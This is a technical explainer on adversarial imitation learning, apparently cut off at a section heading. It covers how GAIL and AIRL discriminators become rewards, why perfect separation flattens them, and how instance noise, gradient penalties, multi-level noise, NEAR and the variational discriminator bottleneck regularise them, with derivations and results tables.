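# Information bottlenecks, input noise, mixup and limited training as regularisers of discriminator rewards

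## How a discriminator becomes a reward, and why perfect separation spoils it

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods for training an agent to behave like an expert using only recordings of the expert, without a hand-written reward for the task. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output serves as the agent's reward, which is higher the more the behaviour resembles the expert's. Researchers use the approach mainly for control problems such as simulated walking and robot manipulation, where showing good behaviour is easier than scoring it.

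A discriminator that perfectly separates expert behaviour from the agent's can give the same score to everything the agent does, and the agent can't learn from a reward that never varies. A worse classifier might therefore make a better reward. Four of the remedies researchers have proposed work by weakening the discriminator: adding random noise to its inputs, putting an information bottleneck inside it, training it on blends of expert and agent data, and limiting how much it trains.

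### The training loop

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot. A demonstration is a recording of the expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) reserves the word for recordings that include the expert's actions, though much work on motion imitation has recordings of the states only. The simplest way to use demonstrations, behavioural cloning, fits the policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. Small errors then lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where the policy has no data and makes more errors. Adversarial imitation lets the agent practise in the environment and scores it in whatever states it reaches.

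Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version, GAIL. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits. These are the agent data.
2. Update the discriminator D so that its output moves towards 1 on expert data and towards 0 on agent data.
3. Compute a reward from D for each pair the agent visited, and update the policy by reinforcement learning to collect more of that reward.

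The third step needs only numbers from the discriminator, so *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats the reinforcement learning routine as a black box that takes in a policy and a reward function. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that, on most of the standard simulated-robot tasks, GAIL needs as few as 200 expert transitions but as many as 25 million of the agent's own steps in the environment.

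Written as one formula, the policy π and the discriminator D play a game over a shared objective:

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

The first two terms are the usual classification objective. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ sets how strongly the method favours randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one task. Their D is the probability that a pair came from the agent, the reverse of the convention here. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) writes the same classification objective with D as the probability that the data came from the expert.

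### From classifier to reward

Let p_E be the density of a state-action pair in the expert data and p_π its density in the agent data. At any one pair, the discriminator's objective is p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D). Setting its derivative, p_E/D − p_π/(1 − D), to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

D* = p_E / (p_E + p_π)

The output of an optimal discriminator, D*, depends only on the density ratio p_E/p_π, which is how often the expert visits a state-action pair relative to the agent. If they visit it equally often, D* is 0.5; if the expert visits it nine times as often, D* is 0.9. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimal discriminator's raw output, before it is converted to a probability, is the log of this ratio, log(p_E/p_π).

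Two rewards dominate the literature. GAIL's is −log(1 − D). The other comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose method goes by the name AIRL, and is log D − log(1 − D). With the optimal discriminator they become:

GAIL reward = log(1 + p_E/p_π)

AIRL reward = log(p_E/p_π)

The two agree closely where the expert is much the more frequent visitor and part company where the agent is.

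| p_E/p_π | D* | GAIL reward | AIRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.62 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

An untrained agent's behaviour falls in the lower rows, where the GAIL reward is nearly flat. A hundredfold improvement in the ratio, from 0.0001 to 0.01, raises the GAIL reward by about 0.01 and the AIRL reward by 4.6. Both rewards grow without bound as D approaches 1. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a variant that caps the GAIL reward because an overconfident discriminator can give very large rewards to poor behaviour.

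### What happens without overlap

Suppose the agent never visits a state-action pair that the expert visits. Then p_E is zero on every pair in the agent data, so the last row of the table applies to all of them and the GAIL reward is zero everywhere the agent goes. A simulated walker that falls at once gets the same reward as one that crosses the room with a slight limp.

In theory, the AIRL reward is minus infinity. In practice, the network outputs a large negative number whose size has little to do with the task. When a classifier can separate its data completely, its loss never reaches a minimum, because making every output more extreme always lowers the loss further. The AIRL reward therefore tends to keep falling as the discriminator trains. Some differences between agent states may survive, for instance if the output falls with distance from the boundary between the classes, but the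 training objective doesn't require those differences to reflect quality.

A constant reward stops learning because it makes the expected policy gradient zero. The standard policy gradient is the average of ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a), where Q is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s. If every step gives the same reward and episodes have a fixed length, Q is the same for every action in a given state. It then factors out of the average, leaving the sum over actions of ∇π(a|s). That sum is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. In practice, the agent's updates then contain only sampling noise.

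There are good reasons to expect complete non-overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that a perfect discriminator exists whenever two distributions occupy separate regions, and also when they lie on thin surfaces in a larger space that cross without running along each other. In the second case, the divergence that the classifier estimates stays at its maximum however close the surfaces are, so it does not change as the imitation improves. Finite data make the problem worse. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) calls the flat optimal discriminator an inevitable consequence of training on samples. Ho and Ermon made a related point about imitation, that in a large environment a finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs with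 an expert count of exactly zero.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, tested this on a simulated humanoid learning to walk from 74 motion clips. They trained the policy with an adversarial method for 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, froze it, and retrained the discriminator to distinguish the clips from the policy's motions. For all three policies, even the one trained longest, the discriminator's accuracy reached 1.0 within 75 iterations and its output on the policy's motions fell rapidly to zero.

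The experiment shows that the perfect separator is easy to find, but ordinary training may not find it, because the discriminator takes a limited number of steps against agent data that keep changing. Diwan and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial imitation works as often as it does, but they leave the question open. In their comparison, the adversarial method and their alternative had the same average pose error in walking, 0.51 metres.

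### A policy is not an image generator

Much of the vocabulary here comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Researchers usually attribute the problem with perfect separation in GANs to a "vanishing gradient", but that explanation needs some changes before it applies to discriminator rewards.

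A GAN's generator learns through the discriminator, D. By the chain rule, the generator's update is the slope of D with respect to the image, multiplied by the slope of the image with respect to the generator's parameters. If D is flat around every generated image, the product is zero. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, for the original GAN loss, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε) when the discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, where M limits how much the images change with the parameters.

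A policy does not get this gradient, because its actions pass through an environment that the algorithm generally cannot differentiate. As Kostrikov and colleagues point out, it receives a reward instead. If a discriminator were shaped like a staircase, flat on every step, a generator would receive no gradient, but a policy could still learn by trying actions that land on different steps and comparing their heights. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a vanishing gradient therefore occurs when good and bad actions earn the same reward. The gradient of D matters only indirectly, because a smooth discriminator is more likely to give intermediate scores to intermediate behaviour. The perfect discriminator of the theorems provides neither a gradient nor differences in reward, since it is flat around the agent data and equals zero at every agent data point.

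This difference affects how far GAN results, including the theorems on input noise, can support claims about imitation. A regulariser that restores the discriminator's slope helps a generator directly, but it helps a policy only if the reward values are also in a sensible order.

### Reward informativeness and how to measure it

A reward is informative to the extent that differences in reward among the agent's own states track differences in how good those states are. A discriminator can score expert states 1 and agent states 0 and still be uninformative, because the policy update compares only things the agent did. Four measurements help assess informativeness, but none is sufficient.

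A reward must vary across agent states to be informative, and this spread is easy to record. Chirra and colleagues plotted the estimated log density ratios that GAIL produced while learning a simplified version of *Space Invaders*. Many lay between −1 and 0, with a tail to about −2 that they associate with near-random play. The GAIL reward is about 0.69 at a log ratio of 0 and 0.13 at −2, so in that game, with a regularised discriminator, the reward had not collapsed. They did object that near-random play still earned some reward. Spread can also be pure noise. When Diwan and colleagues perturbed expert motions by growing amounts and scored them, the discriminator's average output fell with distance from the real data, but its variation at any given distance was large compared with the average.

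One way to test a discriminator for memorisation is to score demonstrations that were kept out of its training. If they score as low as agent data, the discriminator has memorised its examples, and an agent that imitated the expert flawlessly would not be rewarded for it. This only tests how the discriminator scores expert-level behaviour, not how it ranks mediocre behaviour.

Benchmarks usually have a true task reward, which experimenters hide from the agent and can compare with the learned reward. Fu and colleagues did so in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, small enough to plot every state. Disagreement is hard to interpret, however, because two rewards can differ step by step and still have the same best policy. This happens when one reward equals the other plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on future reward and Φ is any function of the state.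 Comparing totals over whole episodes reduces the problem, because these extra terms cancel except at the start and the end.

**The policy's final performance** is what most papers report and what users care about, but it can make a reward that contains no information look useful. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at one half and trained a simulated one-legged hopper on the resulting GAIL reward, a constant 0.69 per step. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. Episodes in that task end when the hopper falls, so any positive constant reward encourages it to stay upright.

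Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, found the opposite case in a grid world where the only way to end an episode early is to reach the goal. A constant negative reward, log 0.5, solved the task every time. The GAIL reward from a trained discriminator solved it in 3% of trials, because a reward that is never negative encourages the agent to wander. Final performance is most reliable as evidence when episodes have a fixed length or the comparison includes a constant-reward baseline. The reward's sign also gives perfect separation a second drawback under the AIRL reward. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training, when the discriminator easily tells expert and agent data apart, the mostly negative rewards lead agents to end their episodes as soon as they can.

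These measurements also describe a reward at one point in training, on the states the agent visits at that point. A reward that passes them can still depend on features irrelevant to the task, or fail once a policy optimises it harder.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Discriminator accuracy, which most training scripts print, is a poor gauge of the reward because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each output falls. Suppose a walker falls in one agent state, stumbles in a second and nearly walks in a third. One discriminator outputs 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4 for these states, and another outputs 0.000001 for all three. Both classify every state correctly as the agent's. The first yields GAIL rewards of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.51, which rise as the walking improves. The second yields the same near-zero reward for all three, so the reward can't guide the policy from falling towards walking.

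Low accuracy is no better as a target, because accuracy near 50% can mean either that the agent has matched the expert or that the discriminator has learned nothing. A discriminator that always outputs one half gives every state the same reward, 0.69 in GAIL or 0 in AIRL, which is as uninformative as perfect separation. But one half is also the correct output everywhere once the agent's data match the expert's, which is why Fu and colleagues consider GAIL's final discriminator unsuitable as a reward for later use.

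The useful range lies between these extremes, and theory is of limited help in finding it. The standard argument that the training loop ends with the agent matching the expert assumes an optimal discriminator at every iteration, but on finite, separable data an optimal discriminator gives the agent nothing to learn from. Every regulariser makes the discriminator follow the density ratio less accurately so that its scores vary across the agent's states, and how much accuracy to give up has to be found by experiment.

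### The standard comparators

The usual baselines are two regularisers from the GAN literature, the gradient penalty and spectral normalisation. A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss that grows as the slope of its output with respect to its input moves away from a target value, typically at points between expert and agent samples. Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector, so that no layer can magnify a difference between inputs. Both limit how steeply the output can change, which makes it harder for the discriminator to jump from near 1 to near 0 between two similar states.

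Kostrikov and colleagues adopted the gradient penalty because a discriminator trained on stored data from earlier policies overfits easily. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) also identifies training on such data as the case where GAN-style imitation most needs careful regularisation. But regularisation can lower performance. On three small arcade games, with 0 for random play and 1 for the expert, Chirra and colleagues measured an average score of 0.85 for GAIL with no regulariser, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation. They took the settings from earlier work instead of tuning them for these games, so the results are better evidence of how sensitive the methods are to their settings than of which method is best.

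## Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs

A perfect discriminator exists because the expert and agent data occupy separate regions, and adding random noise to both can make those regions overlap. *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-Resolution* (Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues, 2016) used this method, which it called instance noise, when training a network to sharpen low-resolution images. Gaussian noise was added to both the real and the generated images before they reached the discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed the same remedy at about the same time. In imitation learning, it means adding a new random vector to every expert and agent sample before each discriminator update.

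### How noise restores overlap

If expert states have density p_E and the noise has density p_σ, where σ is its standard deviation, the noisy expert states have density

(p_E * p_σ)(y) = ∫ p_E(x) p_σ(y − x) dx

This operation, a convolution, replaces every data point with a small cloud and adds up the clouds. The agent's density p_π gets the same treatment, so the optimal discriminator becomes

D*(y) = (p_E * p_σ)(y) / [(p_E * p_σ)(y) + (p_π * p_σ)(y)]

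A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so both terms are positive at every point, however far apart the original data lie, and D* never reaches 0 or 1.

The noise also makes the optimal discriminator unique. When the two distributions do not overlap, the training objective determines D only where there are data. Sønderby and colleagues point out that many classifiers can then separate the distributions with almost the same loss, and training may find a different one each time, even on identical data. The reward for a state the policy has not yet tried would therefore depend on the network's starting weights. Noise spreads the data across the gap between the distributions, so the objective determines D* there too.

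With a finite set of expert samples e_i and agent samples a_j, the AIRL reward from the optimal discriminator has an explicit form:

log meanᵢ exp(−‖y − e_i‖²/2σ²) − log meanⱼ exp(−‖y − a_j‖²/2σ²)

The reward is high for states close to the expert's samples and far from the agent's usual ones. It therefore varies across the agent's states, but this variation is informative only if distance in the state's coordinates reflects quality. Two walkers can have nearly the same joint angles even though only one is about to fall. Arjovsky and Bottou note that choosing the noise amounts to choosing a distance. For example, adding equal noise to an angle in radians and a speed in metres per second gives a difference of one radian the same weight as a difference of one metre per second.

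Matching the expert exactly is still the best the agent can do, because two distributions that are identical after Gaussian noise is added must also have been identical before. Adding the noise convolves each distribution with a Gaussian, which multiplies the distribution's Fourier transform by the Gaussian's. The Gaussian's transform is never zero, so dividing by it recovers the original distribution.

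Both papers conclude that noise makes it safe to train the discriminator to convergence at every step. The discriminator could then be optimal, as the theory assumes, and still give a useful reward. This requires a suitable amount of noise and enough samples to learn the noisy distributions.

### Why noisy labels are no substitute

Label flipping deliberately gives the discriminator some wrong labels. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 with a value such as 0.9, which has the same effect on average. Both make the discriminator less confident without changing the data.

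Suppose a fraction α of the expert samples carry the label "agent". Repeating the earlier derivation with these labels gives

D* = (1 − α) p_E / (p_E + p_π)

On states that only the agent visits, p_E is zero and D* is still zero. If labels are flipped in both directions, D* on those states is α. With α = 0.1, the GAIL reward is then 0.11 and the AIRL reward −2.2 on all of them. The AIRL reward is no longer infinite, but it is still constant. Sønderby and colleagues similarly argue that wrong labels penalise all near-optimal classifiers almost equally, so they don't reduce the number of classifiers to choose from.

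### A two-point example

Put the agent at 0 on a line and the expert at distance d, and add Gaussian noise to both. The log of the density ratio, which is the optimal discriminator's raw output, or logit, is

[x² − (x − d)²] / 2σ² = d(2x − d) / 2σ²

The best classifier labels everything beyond the midpoint "expert". It is right whenever the noise does not carry a sample across the midpoint, so its accuracy is Φ(d/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 1, the rewards at four positions are:

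| Position x | GAIL, σ = 10 | GAIL, σ = 1 | GAIL, σ = 0.1 | AIRL, σ = 1 | AIRL, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (agent) | 0.691 | 0.47 | 2 × 10⁻²² | −0.5 | −50 |
| 0.25 | 0.692 | 0.58 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | −0.25 | −25 |
| 0.5 (midpoint) | 0.693 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (expert) | 0.696 | 0.97 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |

With σ = 1, the discriminator is right 69% of the time, and the GAIL reward rises steadily as the agent moves towards the expert. With σ = 0.1, the discriminator errs about three times in ten million, and the GAIL reward is practically zero around the agent. The AIRL reward from the same discriminator has a slope of 100, so a step of 0.01 towards the expert adds 1 to the reward. The harm from near-perfect separation therefore also depends on the reward formula.

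That slope is a property of the exact optimum, which a trained network would have difficulty reaching. At σ = 0.1 the midpoint is five standard deviations from both points, so training samples almost never fall near it and the network has to extrapolate there. An AIRL reward may keep its slope under weak noise, but the data barely constrain that slope to be correct.

The table doesn't specify whether to score the agent's clean states or noisy copies of them. Arjovsky and Bottou recommend scoring noisy copies of a generator's samples. Clean samples can make up so small a part of the noisy space that errors on them don't increase the discriminator's loss, and a generator could learn to exploit those errors. A policy that receives rewards only for clean states could plausibly do the same. Averaging the reward over several noisy copies of each state would guard against this but require more discriminator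 evaluations.

### How much noise, and when

The noise must be large enough to make distant distributions harder to separate, but too much noise hides the differences that matter. With σ = 10, for example, moving all the way from the agent's position to the expert's raises the GAIL reward by only 0.005.

The right amount of noise also changes as the agent improves. When the agent in the example is 0.1 from the expert, noise with σ = 1, which worked well at the start, gives GAIL rewards of 0.691 at the agent and 0.696 at the expert. Reducing σ to 0.1 restores the original rewards of 0.47 and 0.97. Accuracy depends only on d/σ, so the noise should shrink in proportion to the remaining distance.

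Researchers call this gradual reduction annealing. Sønderby and colleagues suggest adjusting the noise so that the optimal discriminator's loss stays constant. In the two-point example, this means keeping d/σ fixed. For their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used a simpler schedule, lowering the standard deviation linearly from 0.1 to 0. They could not train the models stably without it.

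Arjovsky and Bottou give a theoretical reason to anneal. They measure the gap between the clean distributions by the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other, and prove that

W(p_E, p_π) ≤ 2√V + 2C√JSD

Here V is the expected squared length of the noise vector, C is the diameter of a ball that contains the noisy data, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the noisy distributions, which the discriminator estimates. Training can reduce the JSD term, but 2√V falls only if the noise is reduced. For a state with 105 coordinates and σ = 0.1, 2√V is about 2. The bound is loose, since distributions that match exactly under Gaussian noise also match exactly without it, but it shows how little a near-match under heavy noise guarantees.

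Jenni and Favaro (2019), in *On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise*, trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. A standard GAN scored 46.1. Constant noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values from −1 to 1, made training stable but worsened the score to 94.9 because the generator produced noisy images. Gradually reducing the noise to zero gave 44.5, but the difference from the standard GAN was within the run's own fluctuation.

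A variant that kept the noise constant but showed the discriminator both clean and noisy samples scored 29.7. The noisy samples provide overlap, and the clean ones expose fine differences. Jenni and Favaro also proved that an exact match remains the only optimum for this mixture. Doan, Monteiro and colleagues (2018) ran a smaller test on a target of eight Gaussian clusters in *On-line Adaptative Curriculum Learning for GANs*. They found that noise smoothed the discriminator's decision boundary but degraded the samples unless the noise decayed during training.

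Image quality is only indirect evidence about rewards, because a generator receives the discriminator's gradient and a policy does not. Researchers have also tried noisy inputs with GAIL on humanoid motions and, in the form of image augmentation, in robot tasks.

### High dimensions and the link to gradient penalties

Noise becomes harder to use as the number of coordinates grows. In the two-point example, extra coordinates would make the classifier harder to learn, though they would leave the best possible accuracy unchanged because they carry no information about the class. With σ = 1 and 105 coordinates, a typical noise vector is about 10 units long, while the expert and agent differ by 1 unit in a single direction. The discriminator has to find that direction by averaging over many noisy samples.

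Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, avoided this sampling cost by working out the average effect of the noise analytically. For small noise of variance γ = σ², the expected value of a smooth function f at a noisy point is approximately f(x) + (γ/2)Δf(x), where Δf is the sum of the function's second derivatives. They applied this to log D and log(1 − D) in the discriminator's objective. At the optimal discriminator, p_E/D equals p_π/(1 − D), which makes the second derivatives of D cancel. What remains is the ordinary objective minus a penalty on slopes:

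(γ/2) { E_expert[(1 − D)² ‖∇φ‖²] + E_agent[D² ‖∇φ‖²] }

Here φ is the discriminator's logit. Adding small noise to the inputs is therefore approximately equivalent to a gradient penalty whose strength is the noise variance. Unlike the standard penalty, it has no target slope, and it weights each sample by the discriminator's error on that sample.

Those weights let a discriminator avoid the penalty by separating the data perfectly, which real noise would make impossible. For example, a discriminator's logit might rise linearly from −k/2 at the agent's point to k/2 at the expert's, one unit away. As k grows, the slope grows with it, but the weights shrink roughly as e^(−k), so the penalty and the classification loss both tend to zero. The approximation holds only for small noise and near the optimal discriminator, and a network that has separated its data completely is outside that range.

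The penalty nevertheless helped in practice. Roth and colleagues trained GANs on a flat, two-dimensional pattern of seven clusters placed in three-dimensional space, a case in which a perfect discriminator exists. Every unregularised run collapsed after about 50,000 iterations, while the regularised runs continued well past 200,000. The penalty made training take about 1.4 times as long. The researchers also compared it with explicit noise on CIFAR-10, using up to eight noise vectors per image, and judged by eye that the penalty produced better images.

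They also annealed the penalty, lowering γ exponentially from 2.0 to 0.02. Because γ stays above zero, some regularisation remains at the end of training, when an unregularised discriminator could again find a perfect separation.

### Using many noise levels at once

If no single noise level suits all of training, the discriminator can train on many. *Diffusion-GAN* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) notes that instance noise had not been very effective in practice. It illustrates why with two parallel lines of data a variable distance apart, similar to the two-point example. Without noise, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 at every distance except zero, where it drops to 0. Noise smooths out that jump, but at some noise levels the curve still has flat stretches that give the generator no direction.

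The method borrows the noising process of diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise. For each sample, it picks a random step t, shrinks the sample slightly and adds the amount of noise set for that step. In most versions the discriminator also receives t, so it can make finer comparisons when the samples are less noisy.

The algorithm adapts the range of steps during training. Every four batches, it checks how often the discriminator scores real samples above 0.5. It allows noisier steps if that fraction is above a target and removes some if it is below. The maximum noise rose during training with the image generator StyleGAN2, but rose and then fell with another generator. An annealing schedule that only lowers the noise could not have produced either pattern. The noise may rise because a discriminator can memorise a finite dataset more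 thoroughly the longer it trains, even as the generated images improve.

Wang and colleagues improved StyleGAN2's FID on all six of their image datasets, for example from 4.41 to 2.83 on high-resolution faces. On CIFAR-10, an existing method that augments the discriminator's images did slightly better, with an FID of 2.92 against their 3.19.

### Replacing the classifier with an energy function

Diwan and colleagues applied multiple noise levels to imitation learning and removed the discriminator. Their method, NEAR, learns how closely a motion resembles the expert's using only expert data with added noise, and it finishes learning this before policy training starts.

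Diwan and colleagues first train a network on pairs of successive expert states with Gaussian noise added at one of 50 levels, from σ = 20 down to σ = 0.01. The network outputs one number, the energy, and training adjusts the network until the slope of the energy points from each noisy sample towards the clean one. In their sign convention, higher energy means closer to the expert. The energy serves as the reward, and for an ideal network it would equal the log density of the noisy expert data, up to a constant.

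This is the expert's half of the AIRL reward under instance noise, which is the expert's noisy log density minus the agent's. In the two-point example, the ideal energy is −(x − 1)²/2σ². Its slope at the agent's position is 1/σ², the same as the AIRL reward's, and falls to zero as the agent reaches the expert. Without the agent's half, the reward no longer changes as the policy changes, and an overly accurate classifier cannot make it collapse. But the reward also loses the term that discourages the agent from overusing particular states, so an agent that repeated only the most typical expert motion would score at least as well as one that reproduced the whole range.

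#### Tests of the discriminator

The comparison method was adversarial motion priors (AMP), which trains a discriminator on pairs of successive states and needs no record of the expert's actions. The one that Diwan and colleagues retrained to perfect accuracy was an AMP discriminator.

In a separate test, Diwan and colleagues trained AMP policies on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, froze each one and continued training the discriminator. The rewards still varied widely between runs of the same policy. The size of this variation differed greatly between the three policies and was smaller for those that had trained longer, which they attribute to a growing overlap with the expert data.

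They interpret the variation as a sign of a poor learning signal. This is plausible, but the variation alone doesn't show it, because a policy visits different states on different runs and an informative reward should score those states differently. Separating useful variation from noise would require scoring the same states repeatedly as the discriminator trains, or comparing the rewards with an independent measure of quality. The perfect-accuracy test is stronger evidence of a fault, because the discriminator's output on the policy's motions went to zero in that test.

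#### Results against AMP

Diwan and colleagues trained both methods five times on each of six humanoid motions. They measured pose error, the average distance in metres between the agent's body parts and the expert's after aligning the two motions in time.

| Motion | Expert clips | NEAR pose error | AMP pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
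| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR lost on four motions, tied on walking and led on running by less than the spread between its own runs. It trailed most on the two motions with a single clip. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to estimate the expert's whole distribution, which is hard from one example, while a classifier only has to tell the expert's data from the agent's.

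NEAR did better on a measure of smoothness, coming closer than AMP to the expert on four of the six motions, though not on the crane pose or the spin kick. But a close match in smoothness can be misleading. On the mummy-style walk, NEAR matched the expert's smoothness almost exactly but moved at 0.33 metres per second, against the expert's 0.73 and AMP's 0.98. When the agent also received a reward for reaching a target, NEAR earned more of that reward than AMP while walking (2.75 against 2.23) and running (1.74 against −0.15), but slightly less when it also had to punch the target (3.6 against 3.85).

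These experiments compared NEAR with a version of AMP whose discriminator was regularised by a gradient penalty. They did not include AMP with instance noise, so they can't show whether NEAR's gains and losses come from the noise, from removing the discriminator or from fixing the reward in advance.

Annealing the noise gave NEAR little clear benefit. Training starts with the widest noise, moves to a narrower level when the policy's average return has risen by a set percentage, and moves back if the return falls by the same percentage. In walking, the pose error was 0.51 with annealing and 0.49 with a single fixed noise level of about 9.2, and in running there was no difference. Annealing reduced the error on the crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94, but the fixed-level runs varied by 0.8, and with an added task reward the fixed level did better, 1.23 against 1.33. The return also often dropped when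 the noise narrowed, because some of the agent's motions suddenly lay outside the region where the new energy function was reliable.

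## The variational discriminator bottleneck: how it limits information

With instance noise, someone must choose the size of the noise, in the units of the agent's state, and reduce it as the agent improves. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018), the discriminator learns the size of the noise. It turns each state into a list of numbers called a code, adds noise to the code, and classifies the result. During training, a penalty keeps the information in the noisy code below a set limit. This bottleneck is called the VDB, and GAIL with a VDB in its discriminator is called variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL).

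### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a state X and its code Z, it is

I(X;Z) = E[log p(z|x) − log p(z)]

Here p(z|x) is the density of the code for one state, and p(z) is its density over all states. If the code is independent of the state, the two densities are equal and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2. If half the states come from the expert and half from the agent, a code that reveals only which of the two a state came from carries 1 bit, or 0.693 nats.

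The formula is also an average of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences. KL[p‖q] is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

An information bottleneck trains a code to carry as much information as possible about a label while limiting how much it carries about the input. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, developed a version that works with ordinary neural network training, and the VDB applies it to a discriminator for a different purpose. Alemi and colleagues wanted a classifier of handwritten digits to keep all the information about the digit, which takes up to 3.3 bits for ten possible values, and drop the rest. Their best results came with codes of roughly 10 to 100 bits, and the error rate rose sharply once the code held less than 3.3 bits. The VDB's limit is deliberately set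 below the 1 bit that its two-valued label needs.

### Building the bottleneck

The first part of the discriminator, the encoder, is a neural network that outputs two lists of numbers for each state s: the means μ(s) and the standard deviations σ(s). The code is a random draw

z = μ(s) + σ(s)·ε

where ε is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. Because the randomness sits in ε, which has no parameters, ordinary gradient descent can adjust both the means and the size of the noise. A single linear unit then classifies the code, D(z) = sigmoid(w·z + b).

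Computing I(X;Z) exactly would require p(z), the average of the code distributions over every state in the data. The variational approach puts a simple fixed distribution r(z) in its place, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The average KL divergence from r is then an upper bound on the mutual information:

E KL[p(z|s)‖r(z)] = I(X;Z) + KL[p(z)‖r(z)] ≥ I(X;Z)

For a Gaussian code the divergence has a simple form, with one term for each coordinate j:

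KL = ½ Σ (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²)

The KL penalty blocks two ways of making the noise harmless. An encoder could spread its means so far apart that noise of ordinary size no longer mattered, but a mean of 10 in one coordinate adds 50 nats to the KL divergence. It could also shrink the noise, but reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 adds 1.8 nats per coordinate. Without the penalty, the encoder learns to do these things. Alemi and colleagues saw the learned noise shrink towards zero as they weakened the penalty. Peng and colleagues added noise to a hidden layer without limiting the KL divergence, and they attribute their weaker results to the network learning to make the noise harmless.

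The full problem for the discriminator is to minimise

−E_expert[log D(z)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(z))]

while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over equal numbers of expert and agent states, no higher than the information limit I_c. Peng and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty, β(KL − I_c), and adjust the multiplier β as training proceeds, a procedure called dual gradient descent. One round of VAIL goes as follows:

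1. Run the policy, and take equal numbers of expert and agent states.
2. Encode each state and draw a noisy code z.
3. Take one gradient step on the encoder and the classifier to reduce the classification loss plus β(KL − I_c).
4. Replace β by max(0, β + α(KL − I_c)), where α is a small step size.
5. Give the policy the reward −log(1 − D(μ(s))), and update it by reinforcement learning.

In step 4, β rises while the code carries more information than the limit and falls while it carries less. For motion imitation, Peng and colleagues used codes of 128 numbers, a limit of 0.5 and a step size of 0.00001. With that step size, an excess of 1 nat raises β by only 0.1 over 10,000 updates, so the limit takes effect gradually. Their plots still show the KL divergence settling at the limit.

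They also tried holding β fixed. When it was too small, the results were no better than GAIL's. Large values sped up learning at first but led to worse final policies. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, give a theoretical reason to expect trouble with a fixed β. When the input determines the label, as it does when expert and agent data do not overlap, every β between 0 and 1 gives the same solution to the exact bottleneck problem, a code that holds the entire label. At β = 1, every amount of label information from none to all is equally good, so no value of β picks out a partial amount. The result concerns exact mutual information and unrestricted codes, so it applies only approximately to the VDB, but it favours setting the information limit and adjusting β to meet it.

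### Noise that rescales itself

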